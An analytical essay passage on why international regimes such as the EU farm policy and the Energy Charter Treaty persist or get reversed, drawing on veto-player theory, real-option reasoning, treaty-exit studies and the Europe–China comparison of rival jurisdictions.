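The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf studied the European Community's Common Agricultural Policy, which governments kept although hardly anyone defended it. The policy held food prices far above world levels, which encouraged farmers to produce more than anyone would buy. Europeans paid for this in the shops and again through the taxes that funded buying, storing and disposing of the surplus. Small farmers still did not earn acceptable incomes. In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) expected the policy to survive rather than be abolished or properly reorganised.

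The joint-decision trap arises only when central decisions depend directly on the unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement of member governments. The existing policy must also continue if they fail to agree, with no practical way for a member to leave it.

When states first negotiate a common policy, each remains free to act alone if the talks fail, so none will sign unless it expects to benefit. A unanimity rule at this stage protects every state. Once the policy exists, it stays in force unless all members agree to change it, so one satisfied member can hold the others to it. As circumstances change, the policy fits them less and less well. Unanimity can therefore cause a regime to decay, as well as preserve one that has decayed for other reasons.

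Members also can't easily escape by changing the voting rule, because that too requires their consent. Governments in the Community were more willing to accept disagreeable compromises on policy than to weaken their veto over future decisions. Scharpf calls this arrangement a "local optimum" for everyone with the power to change it, because each small step away from it leaves someone whose consent is needed worse off, even if a large reform would be better overall. Germany, for example, was a net contributor to the Community's budget and had reason to limit farm spending. But it had accepted the farm policy in exchange for a common market in industrial goods, and had insisted on high prices to protect German farmers.

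Members can sometimes pay those who would lose from a change to agree to it. This works badly when the losses are hard to measure or governments distrust one another, and whatever each member already receives becomes the least it will accept. Scharpf contrasts this bargaining with problem solving, in which governments concentrate on a common goal and settle separately who pays. He thought problem solving would escape the trap but was difficult to sustain. Even the modest farm reform of 1984, which set quotas for milk, required both the threat of a British exit and the threat of bankruptcy.

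Scharpf's argument fits global regimes imperfectly. The trap requires that members be unable to leave without unreasonable loss, but most treaties have exit clauses or can be left under the default rules in some circumstances. The example above suggests that a legal right to leave might make little difference, because a state that gives notice still goes from 100 to 31. The argument does not apply where the loss is small, and Scharpf explicitly excludes associations that members can easily quit.

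Scharpf revised the argument in *The Joint-Decision Trap Revisited* (2006), accepting that he had paid too little attention to the European Commission and the Court of Justice, which could change policy without the agreement of all the governments. His *De-Constitutionalization and Majority Rule* (2016) returns to the trap and considers a move from consensus to legitimate majority decisions. The 2006 revision makes Europe look less stuck than it did in 1988, but it gives less reason for optimism about global regimes, few of which have a court or commission with comparable powers.

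### One more veto

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Policy change becomes less likely when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when each is more united internally.

When reform requires unanimity, the distance between states' preferences can matter more than the number of states with a veto. For example, on a scale of strictness from 0 to 100, the current licensing rules might be at 60 and the ideals of 99 states between 20 and 50. Each state wants rules as close as possible to its own ideal, so all 99 would accept a cut to 50. If the hundredth state's ideal is 35, it also prefers 50 to 60, and its veto changes nothing. If its ideal is 65, it has the most extreme preference and will block any cut, even though the other 99 states want one.

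A government that signs the new treaty may also need approval at home from coalition partners or both chambers of parliament. Each of these is a veto player too, so opposition within one country can still block a reform that all 100 delegations support.

### What the voting rule changes

If 100 states each back a reform with probability 0.8 and decide independently, the chance that all of them back it is about one in five billion. Even if each state were 99 per cent likely to agree, they would reach unanimity only about 37 per cent of the time. With the probability at 0.8, a three-quarters majority would form about 91 per cent of the time.

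Majorities of this size are sensitive to small changes in support, however. If each state's probability of backing the reform falls from 0.8 to 0.7, a three-quarters majority forms only about 16 per cent of the time. A two-thirds majority still forms about 78 per cent of the time. The difference between needing 75 votes and needing 67 may sound like a detail for lawyers, but here it changes the reform from a long shot to the likely result. (The International Whaling Commission needs three-quarters of the votes to change its catch limits.)

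States vote in regional blocs, follow powerful allies and trade support on one subject for support on another, so their decisions are not independent. Suppose the 100 states form ten blocs of ten, and each bloc votes as one and backs the reform with probability 0.8. The chance of unanimity rises from practically nothing to about 11 per cent, while the chance of a three-quarters majority falls from 91 to 68 per cent. If all the states copied a single leader, the reform would have an 80 per cent chance of passing under any voting rule.

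Assuming that votes are independent also overstates the chance that a reform will eventually pass. If each year's vote were independent, a reform with a 16 per cent chance this year would have about an 83 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten annual votes. But governments usually vote no because the reform would hurt them, and it would hurt them next year too. If the same 30 states oppose it every time, it can never win a three-quarters majority.

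A lower voting threshold also helps only if the result binds the minority. Unless a treaty says otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it under the *Vienna Convention*. A vote of 80 to 20 would therefore leave the members with two sets of rules. In the earlier example, the 80 would get 110 each and the 20 would get 20 each. The minority would be under strong pressure to join, but that pressure would come from the new network rather than the vote.

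### People with a stake in the old rules

So far, we have treated each state as a single actor with one set of interests. In practice, the officials who negotiate on licensing may benefit from rules that their country would be better off without.

According to the organisational theories that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni reviews, secretariat staff whose organisation has finished its work look for new tasks that would justify keeping it, rather than accept that they are obsolete. If engineers made the licensed technology harmless, its international inspectors might propose to inspect something else. That could be useful, since they have skills and a working organisation, but the people who know most about whether the regime is still necessary could also lose their jobs if it ended.

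Scharpf found that lobbyists, specialist officials in national ministries, and members of parliamentary committees also had a stake in European joint policy. Joint programmes gave them extra money and more places to exert influence. Voters disliked the results but had trouble punishing anyone, because responsibility was spread over so many governments.

Firms that already hold licences may resist reform for a different reason. Suppose a firm spent $50 million to meet the old conditions, and lighter rules would let a competitor enter the market for $5 million. The firm would save on future compliance but could easily lose more to the competitor, so it may defend rules it once opposed. Consumers would gain from the competition, but each would gain only a little, which is the imbalance Olson described.

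Sanctions on outsiders turn these domestic interests into a reason for other states to stay. Members might, for instance, ban imports from unlicensed installations to enforce the rules and protect their own firms. The earlier example represents such sanctions as a penalty of 20. The penalty would probably weaken as states left, because fewer would remain to impose it. If it shrank in proportion, movers would overtake stayers at 41 per cent instead of 45.

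Such barriers can also bring in new members who don't much like the rules. Scharpf notes that farm exporters such as Denmark, Ireland and Spain had a strong incentive to join the Community because its farm policy shut out products from non-members. Their decision to join is therefore poor evidence that they thought the policy was good. Once they had joined, reform required their consent too.

### What changes as membership nears the whole world

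Some of these pressures depend on how old a regime is, and the number of member states has little effect on them. Inspectors gain experience, firms invest and staff become attached to their jobs whether a regime has 40 member states or 100.

Moving together is harder when the old regime has more members, provided that the states outside it share a better set of rules. If 40 of the 100 states already used the new rules, a single state that left the old regime would get 71 instead of 60, so it would leave without waiting for others. If only 20 states were outside, 16 members would have to leave together to do better than those that stayed. If none were outside, 36 would have to leave together. Outside states would help much less if they each had different rules, because a state that left would share rules with only one other.

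Unanimity also gets harder as membership grows. If each state backs reform with probability 0.8 and decides independently, the six original members of the European Community would all agree about 26 per cent of the time, and the twelve members it had by 1986 only about 7 per cent. Each new member also raises the chance that some state holds an extreme position. Under a majority rule, adding members can make agreement more or less likely. A three-quarters majority is more likely among 100 states than among 20 if each backs reform with probability 0.8 (91 per cent against 80), but less likely if the probability is 0.7 (16 against 42).

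Sanctions also become more powerful as more states join them. In a world of 100 states, a state shut out by 60 others can still trade with the remaining 39, but one shut out by all 99 has no trading partners. If the threat of exclusion works, members rarely have to carry it out, so it costs them very little.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organisations with global membership were significantly more likely to survive than regional ones. She attributes this to their broad and varied membership, which lets them diversify their activities so that a shock in one region does less damage. If so, their survival is a sign of health. But they might also survive because their members struggle to agree on an alternative, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from survival rates alone.

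## What does it cost to reverse a worldwide rule?

Even if all 100 states agreed on the lighter licensing rules, switching to them would still have costs, and different people would bear different parts of them.

Firms would pay for new equipment, training and software, but this cost is easy to overstate. A firm that spent $50 million meeting the old conditions can't recover that money whichever rules apply next year. The change costs it only what it must spend to meet the new conditions, plus the remaining value of anything it has to scrap. The profits it loses to new competitors largely go to its customers. Governments can also mistakenly treat their past efforts as a reason to keep a regime. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, cite theories in which states keep an organisation partly because founding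 it took them so long.

Governments would have to pay diplomats to renegotiate the rules. That expense is small, but firms may put off building anything until they know which rules they will face. During the years when only some states have ratified the new rules, exporters would need two licences and inspectors would have to learn two rulebooks. Other states may also lose some trust in the state that left first.

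The old rules may also still be preventing some harm, and the people who live near the installations would bear the risk of losing that protection. In year 30, the old regime prevents 3 units of harm a year, so two years without enforcement would lead to 6 units of harm on average. But that average could come from a 1-in-200 chance each year of an accident that does 600 units of harm. In that case, the two years would probably pass without harm, with a small chance of harm 100 times the average.

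### Why waiting can be rational

Suppose these costs add up to 200 units for the whole group. The members pay once and can't recover the money if they later reverse the change. They discount the future at 5 per cent a year, so a permanent saving of 10 a year is worth 10/0.05 = 200 today. If they were certain of the saving, they should switch whenever it exceeded 10 a year.

Now suppose the saving depends on whether a new design proves safe. It is equally likely to be 20 or 4 a year, an average of 12, and the members will learn which in a year. If they switch now, they pay 200 for a change worth 240 on average, a gain of 40. If they wait, they will switch only if the saving is 20, which makes the change worth 400 and gains them 200. Since the chance of that is one half, waiting gains them 100 on average, or about 95 after discounting for a year. Waiting is better, even though switching now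 is profitable on average, because it spares the members from paying 200 for a change that may be worth only 80.

Economists call this a real option, because the members have the right to make an irreversible choice later, much as the holder of a financial option has the right to buy later. Avinash Dixit used the idea in *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992) to explain why firms hesitate both to enter profitable markets and to leave unprofitable ones. Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the standard model in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In that model, the saving fluctuates continually. Suppose the saving has no trend and a volatility of 20 per cent a year. How large should it be before the members switch?

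Call the current saving x and the trigger T. When the saving reaches T, switching is worth T/0.05 − 200, or 20T − 200. That gain lies an unknown time ahead, so the members have to discount it. The average discount factor is (x/T)^β, where β is the positive solution of

½ × 0.2² × β(β − 1) = 0.05.

The left side is the rate at which the average of x^β grows when x fluctuates in this way, and it has to match the discount rate. The solution is β = (1 + √11)/2, or about 2.16. The members then choose T to make (x/T)^β × (20T − 200) as large as possible. A higher trigger brings a bigger gain, but later. Setting the derivative to zero gives 20T(β − 1) = 200β, so

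T = 10 × β/(β − 1) ≈ 10 × 1.86 = 18.6.

Uncertainty therefore multiplies the break-even saving by 1.86. If the saving is 15, for example, switching at once is worth 100, but waiting until it reaches 18.6 is worth about 108. Replacing the regime today would be better than keeping it for ever but worse than waiting, so its survival at this point is not evidence of lock-in. A saving that starts at 10 has only about a 54 per cent chance of ever reaching 18.6, so an inefficient regime can last indefinitely without any of its members making a mistake.

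The multiplier depends heavily on volatility. The trigger is 13.7 at 10 per cent volatility and 25 at 30 per cent. Steady decay lowers the trigger only a little. If the saving grows by an average of 2 per cent a year and volatility is 20 per cent, the trigger is 16.3.

### When waiting is a mistake

The argument for waiting assumes that the members will learn something in the meantime. But if they can find out whether the lighter rules work only by trying them, they may never get the evidence they are waiting for.

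It also assumes that the reversal cost stays at 200, but the cost may rise as firms build more equipment to the old specifications and more officials train in the old rules. Suppose the saving is certain to stay at 15 a year, but the cost grows by 4 per cent a year. After ten years the cost is 296, and switching is still just worthwhile. After eleven it is 308, and the members should keep the old rules, even though they would have gained by switching in year 1.

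The calculation also treats 100 states as one decision-maker. Suppose the saving is 20 a year, which is above the trigger. Each state's share of the saving is 0.2 a year, worth 4 today, and its share of the cost is 2. If the first state to move has to spend another 10 on running separate rules, it loses 8 even if it gets its full share of the saving. It may well lose far more, since a state that leaves alone gives up most of the benefit of sharing rules. A cost that is small for the group can therefore deter any state from going first.

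European governments have a similar problem with their investment treaties with Russia, which Moscow has used to pursue claims against European companies. Powers (2026), in *Bonfire of the treaties*, reports that several governments want the EU to scrap all 16 together, so that Moscow is less able to retaliate against any single country. Belgium has particular reason not to act alone, because it holds most of the roughly €200 billion of Russian assets in Europe. By September 2026, Lithuania was the only EU country to have ended its treaty.

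### How much trust does a leaver lose?

Averell Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, measured how other states respond when one leaves a treaty. The data cover 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. Schmidt focused on 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty by itself, and compared the treaty's remaining members with similar states outside it. In the seven years after an exit, the remaining members joined 7.9 per cent fewer of the treaties that the leaver belonged to, relative to the outsiders. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368.

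The outsiders did not noticeably change their behaviour. Withdrawals are public, so if exit simply showed that a state was unreliable, outsiders should have become more cautious too. Schmidt concludes that states react when commitments made to them are broken. A global regime has almost no outsiders, so a state that left one would damage its relations with nearly everybody. Schmidt also found larger effects when the treaty had at least 20 members and when a major power withdrew.

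In 1966, France left the agreement on the status of NATO forces, and President de Gaulle told the United States that its troops must leave the country. Other NATO members joined fewer treaties with France until 1970, but were back to their earlier level by 1972. Across all 222 cases, however, the decline was still visible after ten years.

A loss of 8 per cent would not by itself deter a state with a strong reason to leave. But that figure is an average that includes exits from treaties hardly anyone cared about, so leaving an important one probably brings a larger loss. The estimate also concerns states that leave while others remain bound. Schmidt contrasts these exits with co-ordinated endings, such as that of the Warsaw Pact in 1991. If 100 states acted together, they could probably avoid most of the damage.

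Reversing a rule can also harm people who had no part in the dispute. Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, found that a member's exit from a treaty led the remaining members to reform it, but slowed the reform of similar treaties with comparable memberships. The slowdown outweighed the extra reform.

Bakaki and Böhmelt (2023), in *New Deals “The Second After Leaving?”*, tested the Brexit campaign's idea that a country freed from a large organisation could quickly negotiate trade deals. They found that leaving an economic organisation significantly lowered a state's chance of ratifying a new preferential trade agreement. The effect wore off after about a year, much sooner than the decline Schmidt found in multilateral treaties. So even if a state's relations remain strained after it leaves, it may not have to wait long for trade partners.

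### The Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty, signed in Lisbon in 1994, is an unusually clear case of states trying to escape rules they had come to regret. It has never been a global regime, and most of its members are in Europe and Central Asia. Article 26 lets a foreign energy investor take a government to arbitration for breaking the treaty's promises of fair treatment. Investors had brought 162 known cases by December 2023, about 70 per cent of them by an investor from one EU state against another EU state, according to *What Options Remain for Investor-State Arbitration Under the ECT?* (2026), by the law firm Aceris Law. Critics objected that oil, gas and coal companies could claim compensation when governments adopted climate policies.

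A member can leave on a year's notice. But Article 47(3), the survival clause, protects investments made before the exit for another 20 years. The clause has a sensible purpose, since nobody would build a power station on the strength of a promise that the host government could cancel in a year. It does not expose a leaver to claims that it would have avoided by staying under the same text. Instead, it delays the benefit of leaving. If none of a saving of 10 a year arrived for 20 years, the saving would be worth about 75 today instead of 200, and the break-even saving would rise from 10 to about 27. (The delay is less severe in practice, because new investments lose protection as soon as the exit takes effect.)

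Italy left the treaty in 2016. The other members began discussing a modernised version in November 2017 and had a draft by June 2022, but the EU's governments could not agree to support it, and the treaty's conference postponed the vote that November. France, Germany, Poland and others gave up on the talks and decided to leave. Euronews (2023) reported in February that the European Commission, which had defended the reform, now recommended that the whole EU leave.

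Some governments still wanted to stay. Under the compromise of May 2024, the EU and Euratom, its atomic energy community, would withdraw, while governments that wished to could support the modernisation (Belgian Foreign Ministry, 2024). The conference adopted the modernisation in December 2024, and the EU's exit took effect on 28 June 2025.

The reform narrows the grounds on which investors can sue, and stops investors from one EU state from suing another EU state under the treaty. According to the law firm Steptoe (2025), new fossil-fuel investments in the EU lost protection on 3 September 2025. Existing investments in the EU states that still belong to the treaty are due to lose it ten years later under the provisional timetable, and by the end of 2040 at the latest.

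The reform did not change the survival clause, and states that had already left do not benefit from the new text. The Netherlands, whose exit took effect on the same day as the EU's, must still protect existing gas investments under the old terms until June 2045. If it had stayed and applied the reform, that protection could have ended in September 2035. The Dutch gave notice in June 2024, after the May compromise had cleared the way for the reform but about six months before the conference adopted it.

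Steptoe describes three versions of the Energy Charter Treaty applying at once. States that have left must still give the old protections to investments made before they left. Of the 40 states still in the treaty in September 2025, 29 were due to apply the whole reform provisionally, while 11 kept most of the old text. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Several States Not Provisionally applying ECT Reform* (2025) notes that several governments that declined to apply the changes had spent years negotiating them and had voted for them. The full reform enters into force only once three-quarters of the members have ratified it, and then only for those that have. Slovakia ratified it in March 2026 and Croatia in September.

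Most claims were between EU countries, so EU governments tried to switch off the survival clause for those claims on their own. On 18 February 2026, the EU and every member state except Hungary signed an agreement on how to read the treaty. Its text, attached to the European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2025/1904* (2025), declares that Article 26 never allowed an investor from one EU state to sue another. On this reading, the survival clause had no such right to prolong. Euratom could not take part because this required unanimity and one delegation objected, according to a Council of the European Union document.

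The agreement took effect on 25 June 2026 between Germany and Sweden, and by early September it also bound France and Bulgaria, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026). The other signatories had yet to ratify it.

Whether the agreement stops the claims depends on arbitrators and on courts outside the EU. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in 2021 that Article 26 does not cover disputes within the EU, but most tribunals have refused to drop cases on that ground. Early in 2026, a Singapore court found that Article 26 did cover such disputes and upheld an award of £183 million against Poland. An investor who wins such an award can try to collect it wherever the losing government has assets.

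The agreement also leaves investors from non-EU countries such as Switzerland and Japan with all their rights. IISD's *Model Inter Se Agreement to Neutralize the Survival Clause of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2024) is a draft that EU and non-EU states could sign, but each non-EU government would have to agree to give up its own investors' protection. States that leave together can cancel the clause only among themselves, which could work well for the EU because so many of the claims came from inside it.

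Investors have brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty against countries that had already left it or given notice to leave. Rockhopper, a British oil company, brought a claim over Italy's ban on offshore drilling after Italy had left. It won €190 million plus interest in 2022, but a review committee annulled the award in 2025. ArcelorMittal now has a case against Italy over its investment in a steel company. ExxonMobil's Belgian subsidiary sued the Netherlands over the Groningen gas field in September 2024, after the Dutch had given notice but before they had formally left. The campaign group CAN Europe's *Fresh wave of countries abandons Energy Charter Treaty* (2026) also lists a claim for at least €175 million by the oil company Klesch against the EU, Germany and Denmark over a windfall tax.

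Leaving a treaty may also achieve less than it appears to, because many states have made investors similar promises in other treaties. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite research showing that investment treaties overlap so much that most or all of the legal protections remain when a state leaves one. Sweden, for instance, is still party to many other treaties that let investors sue.

Governments have nevertheless kept leaving. In January 2026, the Commission urged the EU states still in the treaty to withdraw without delay. Iceland, Ireland, Romania, Bulgaria, Moldova and Sweden gave notice between March and October, according to the Energy Charter Secretariat's *All News* page. By then, 15 of the EU's 27 members had left or given notice. Romania's exit takes effect on 23 May 2027, so investments the treaty covers on that date will stay protected for another 20 years, until 2047. If a government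 already expects to leave under the old text, waiting delays the end of that 20-year period. It may also add to the investments the clause will cover, although new fossil-fuel projects in the EU no longer qualify.

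## What is lost when no jurisdiction stays outside?

A government considering leaving the Energy Charter Treaty could check whether energy companies still invested in countries that had never joined. If all 100 states belong to the licensing regime, their governments have no outside country to compare themselves with.

Suppose a 101st state had stayed out and let people run the technology under lighter rules. Officials elsewhere could compare its accidents and costs with their own. An engineer who couldn't get a licence at home could move there and build the project anyway, and other governments might relax their rules to keep engineers from leaving. A government that wanted to switch to lighter rules could copy that state's statute, hire its inspectors and share its rules from the first day.

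An outsider may provide some of these and not others. A country that publishes its accident records but admits no foreigners provides evidence without refuge. A refuge puts no pressure on a government that is glad to see its dissidents go. And a small haven may produce little evidence about safety. If the annual chance of a serious accident in a country is 1 in 200 under strict rules and 1 in 100 under lighter ones, the chance of ten years without an accident is 95 per cent under the strict rules and 90 per cent under the lighter ones. A decade without an accident in the haven would therefore be weak evidence that its lighter rules were as safe as strict ones. The same decade would provide much more evidence about costs, which arise every year.

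### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two ways to respond to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave it, as customers do when they change brands, or they can stay and complain, which he called voice. (He called leaving "exit", but here it is people and firms that leave a jurisdiction, not states that leave a regime.)

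Officials have more reason to listen to a firm that could move abroad. But departures can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which ran badly despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained loudest sent their goods by road instead, and because the railways could rely on public money, the lost business put little pressure on them to improve. By this reasoning, losing the last outside jurisdiction might do some good, since dissatisfied engineers would have to stay and argue. But a government they persuaded might still need 99 others to agree before the rules could change.

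Charles Tiebout's earlier model, in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), relies entirely on people's ability to leave. They choose among towns much as shoppers choose among goods, and move to the one whose taxes and services suit them best. The model needs strong assumptions. People move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from. They live on dividends, so they don't need a job in any particular place. No town's policies affect the residents of another. Each town has an ideal size, and towns below it try to attract newcomers.

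Little of this is true of countries. Visas, languages and families keep most people in the country where they were born, and an accident at a badly run installation could harm people across the border. Money moves more easily than people, so governments feel more pressure from investors than from villagers living beside an installation, which is one way a race to the bottom can start.

An opponent of world government, in an essay published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that moving is a better way to choose a government than voting. One vote almost never changes an election, so voters have little reason to study policy, whereas people deciding where to live will get what they choose and so have good reason to learn about it. The same writer objects to the OECD's plan for a 15 per cent minimum tax on multinational firms because it would suppress tax competition between governments.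 Supporters want the plan for the same reason. The two sides disagree about whether that competition makes policy better or worse, so losing it isn't always harmful.

East Germany's last year is a rare case in which all four benefits of an outsider were visible at once. East Germans could see on West German television how people lived across the border. When Hungary opened its border in 1989, thousands left, and their departures encouraged those who stayed to protest. Hirschman, who wrote about the case in 1993, had previously expected departures to weaken protest. A year later, the country adopted most of West Germany's laws.

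### Uniform rules without a treaty

These benefits arise only if jurisdictions have different rules, and having many governments doesn't guarantee that. Hanson takes up this problem in *The World Forager Elite*, a blog post from the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. The book *Where's My Flying Car?* blames American regulation for killing off nuclear power and new kinds of aircraft. But if one country gives up a useful technology, dozens of others should be more eager to develop it, and Hanson asks why they weren't.

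Hanson argues that elites around the world talk to one another until they reach a consensus, which regulators everywhere then come under pressure to follow. He compares this to bands of foragers, who gossiped about a problem until they agreed on what to do. Anyone who then did something else lost status.

He concedes that nuclear power may have a different explanation, because the major powers worried about weapons and few countries could build reactors. Some of his other examples are harder to explain that way. Nearly every country copied the American decision to nationalise the radio spectrum instead of treating it as property. China did not become the haven for human cloning many people had predicted. Early in 2020, health authorities that had been planning to treat the new coronavirus like earlier ones switched to lockdowns and masks, and most of the world did the same.

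One of Hanson's readers thought regulators were simply converging on best practice. Another asked what would weed out rules that are too strict. Readers also doubted that elites were responsible. In aviation, the pressure for new rules may come mostly from the families of crash victims and their lawyers.

The readers' account explains well why rules tighten after a crash, but less well why countries kept copying America's spectrum policy, which had nothing to do with accidents. The pandemic, however, is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Italian hospitals were filling with patients by early March, which casts doubt on his claim that regulators changed course together without strong new evidence. Not every government did the same, either. Sweden avoided a general lockdown and kept its primary schools open, so researchers could compare it with its neighbours.

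### Why an informal consensus can reverse quickly

Hanson says that regulators who deviate get much more of the blame if something goes wrong. Suppose a regulator gets 1 unit of blame for a failure under rules that everyone shares and 10 units under rules that only one country uses. If the shared rules fail in 5 per cent of years, a regulator who follows them can expect 0.05 units of blame a year. With different rules that failed half as often, the regulator could expect 0.25 units, so a cautious regulator keeps the worse rules.

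Now suppose that elite opinion moves to the different rules and most countries adopt them. A regulator who keeps the old rules can expect 0.5 units of blame, compared with 0.025 for switching. The fear of standing out that kept the old rules in place now gives regulators a reason to drop them. No state has to give notice or ratify anything, and no survival clause applies. In *Explaining Regulation*, Hanson adds that elites favour strong regulatory powers because they want authorities to quickly enact whatever elites agree on.

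An informal consensus may therefore be much easier to abandon than a treaty, but its replacement needn't be better. If the newly fashionable rules failed in 10 per cent of years, twice as often as the old ones, following them would bring only 0.1 units of blame, and regulators would still switch. They would also find it hard to discover their mistake because, as Hanson notes, policy in such a world varies far more over time than between places. Researchers could then compare only the years before and after a change, when much else was changing too.

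Sometimes one jurisdiction does break away. For decades, governments had mostly handed out radio spectrum licences themselves. New Zealand broke that seemingly worldwide consensus around 1990, when it began to auction tradable rights to the spectrum. John McMillan's *Selling Spectrum Rights* (1994) describes how badly some of the auctions went. The highest bidder paid only the second-highest bid, so one firm that had offered NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6. The United States, which held its first spectrum auction in 1994, could learn from New Zealand's mistakes as well as its idea.

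### Would more competent government help?

Hanson has long worried about world government, but he thought one wouldn't last because existing forms of government were too incompetent at that scale. His own invention, futarchy, made him more worried. In this system, voters choose goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. If it works as well as he hopes, it would let organisations grow much larger without becoming unmanageable.

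In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that weak government may have been a big reason past societies had so much competition. Societies with stronger government could manage with less. Among these, the ones with good goals would improve faster, and the rest would get worse faster. Hanson expects this variety to be useful in the long run, after a possibly painful transition, but there can be variety only if there are several societies. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considers a futarchy that governs the whole world and is meant to last as long as possible while keeping residents happy. Such a government might be very good at preventing rivals from arising.

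A reader replied that a world government seems remote because the UN, NATO and the EU are all getting weaker. But a licensing regime could have a smaller version of the same problem, with no jurisdiction left outside it. When enforcement is weak, officials overlook small unlicensed installations, which creates informal havens. Better inspectors would close these havens even if the rules were bad.

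In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that any worldwide institution could be more persistent because it has no competition or pressure from outside. He is thinking mainly of a world government or a single dominant country. States in a licensing regime would still compete over taxes, schools and much else, but that competition wouldn't expose bad licensing rules, because those rules would burden every state alike.

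### Divided Europe and unified China

The contrast between Europe and China is the largest historical test of the value of rival jurisdictions. In *Escape from Rome*, the historian Walter Scheidel points out that Rome ruled more than 80 per cent of Europe's people and no later power ruled more than about 20 per cent. In China, later dynasties kept rebuilding the empire. Scheidel considers Europe's failure to rebuild the Roman Empire the most important precondition for the Industrial Revolution.

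Early in the fifteenth century, China's Ming dynasty sent fleets on long voyages overseas, and then stopped. *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (Koyama 2021), a review of Scheidel's book, quotes his description of the voyages as "a textbook case of monopolistic decision making". They were enormously expensive, brought no material benefit and ended when opinion at court changed. Stopping them may have been the right decision, but no other ruler in China could try a cheaper version. Europe had several rulers, so Columbus could take his plan to Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down.

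Scheidel also thinks that Europe's many states gave dissidents and capital somewhere to go. A review from the Cato Institute notes that merchants could choose between routes, which pushed down tolls. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, as summarised by Koyama, makes a similar argument about ideas. Thinkers persecuted by one ruler could move to another's territory and continue their work, and conservatives could not co-ordinate to suppress an idea everywhere. In China, the Qing state often persecuted intellectuals.

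Mokyr's argument depends on Europe having been culturally united as well as politically divided. Scholars corresponded across the continent in what they called the Republic of Letters, so an idea that survived in one place could reach the others. Without those letters, thinkers could still have found refuge, but the rest of Europe would have learned very little from them. If Hanson is right, though, elites who talk constantly may come to agree on what to suppress.

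Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, see advantages in both political unity and division. One authority ruled China for 1,008 of the 1,800 years before 1800, while the number of states in Europe rose from 37 in the year 600 to 114 by 1300. Unity spared China much wasteful rivalry and kept taxes lower, so its population grew faster in peacetime. But China was more vulnerable to rare disasters. Europe had more wars between states, yet by rough estimates only two of its wars before 1750 killed more than five million people, compared with five in China. If they are right, having several jurisdictions is useful even when none of them innovates, because the collapse of one need not bring down the rest.

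Their explanation also makes the comparison harder to interpret. They argue that attacks by steppe nomads encouraged China to unify, and they find that nomads played some part in the very deadly wars they discuss. The death tolls may therefore reflect China's closeness to the steppe, and a divided China might have fared no better.

Europe's division also did great harm. Scheidel told Stanford News (2019) that the roughly 1,500 years up to the Second World War were full of conflict. Some of the supposed benefits of division came from war, which pushed rulers to build stronger states, so regulators who compete peacefully wouldn't necessarily produce the same benefits.

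The timing is also hard to explain. A reviewer for Reason asks why, if division is the key to innovation, Europe took so many centuries to become richer than China. Ko and colleagues note that China was the most economically developed part of the world for much of that time.

Koyama finds Scheidel's emphasis on political division fairly persuasive, but says nobody yet knows how much it mattered. The comparison between Europe and China motivated most of the research, and scholars have studied India and the Middle East in much less detail. Europe and China differed in too many other ways for that comparison to isolate the effect of having many states. The history makes it plausible that rival jurisdictions protect projects a single ruler would end, but we can't use it to estimate how much innovation would disappear if 100 independent states shared rules on one technology.

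### Can one authority run its own experiments?

A single authority could try different rules in different places and keep whatever worked. China has done this on an enormous scale since the 1980s. Its ministries have tested policies at "experimentation points", a limited number of provinces, cities or counties, before deciding whether to extend them nationwide. Many scholars credit this practice with much of China's economic rise.

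In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 such experiments between 1980 and 2020. About 54 per cent of the policies became national policy, so the government dropped many of the ideas it tested. They examined whether the trial sites were typical, whether officials behaved normally during trials and whether Beijing drew the right conclusions.

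In 81 per cent of the experiments, the trial sites had a higher average income per person in the year before the experiment than other places did, although China's planning commission says that sites should be fairly representative. For trials in cities and counties, the comparison was with places in the same province. Officials had personal reasons to choose unrepresentative sites. Taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22 per cent increase in a local politician's chance of promotion, and places whose leaders had more to gain from promotion took part in more experiments. Provinces where a minister had once worked also received 29 per cent more experiments from that minister's ministry. These incentives could explain nearly half of the bias towards richer sites.

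Local governments running a trial also spent about 5 per cent more on the relevant policy area, but other places did not raise their spending in the same way when the policy went national. Beijing apparently failed to allow for such differences. Wang and Yang estimate that if one county's land revenue doubled during a trial for reasons unrelated to the policy, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national.

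When policies did go national, their effect on local economic growth was 74 per cent smaller than in the trials. An error of that size could easily lead the licensing regime's members to switch when they shouldn't. If a trial suggested that a switch costing 200 units was worth 400, and the benefit then shrank by 74 per cent, the switch would be worth only 104.

One experiment gave counties more control over their finances by letting provinces deal with them directly. The early sites were mostly rich and did well. Later rounds included poorer counties, whose economies did worse under the reform. Wang and Yang calculate that extending it to the whole country would have had no net effect. The trials ended in 2015 and the reform did not go national. That looks like the right decision, though it came only after more than ten years of trials in 1,246 counties.

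The published version of the study, *Policy Experimentation in China* (2025), keeps the three main findings. These findings don't show that China would have done better without trials, a question Wang and Yang leave open. A biased trial may still be better than a guess, and a government could reduce the bias by choosing sites by lottery and giving them no more money than other places will get later.

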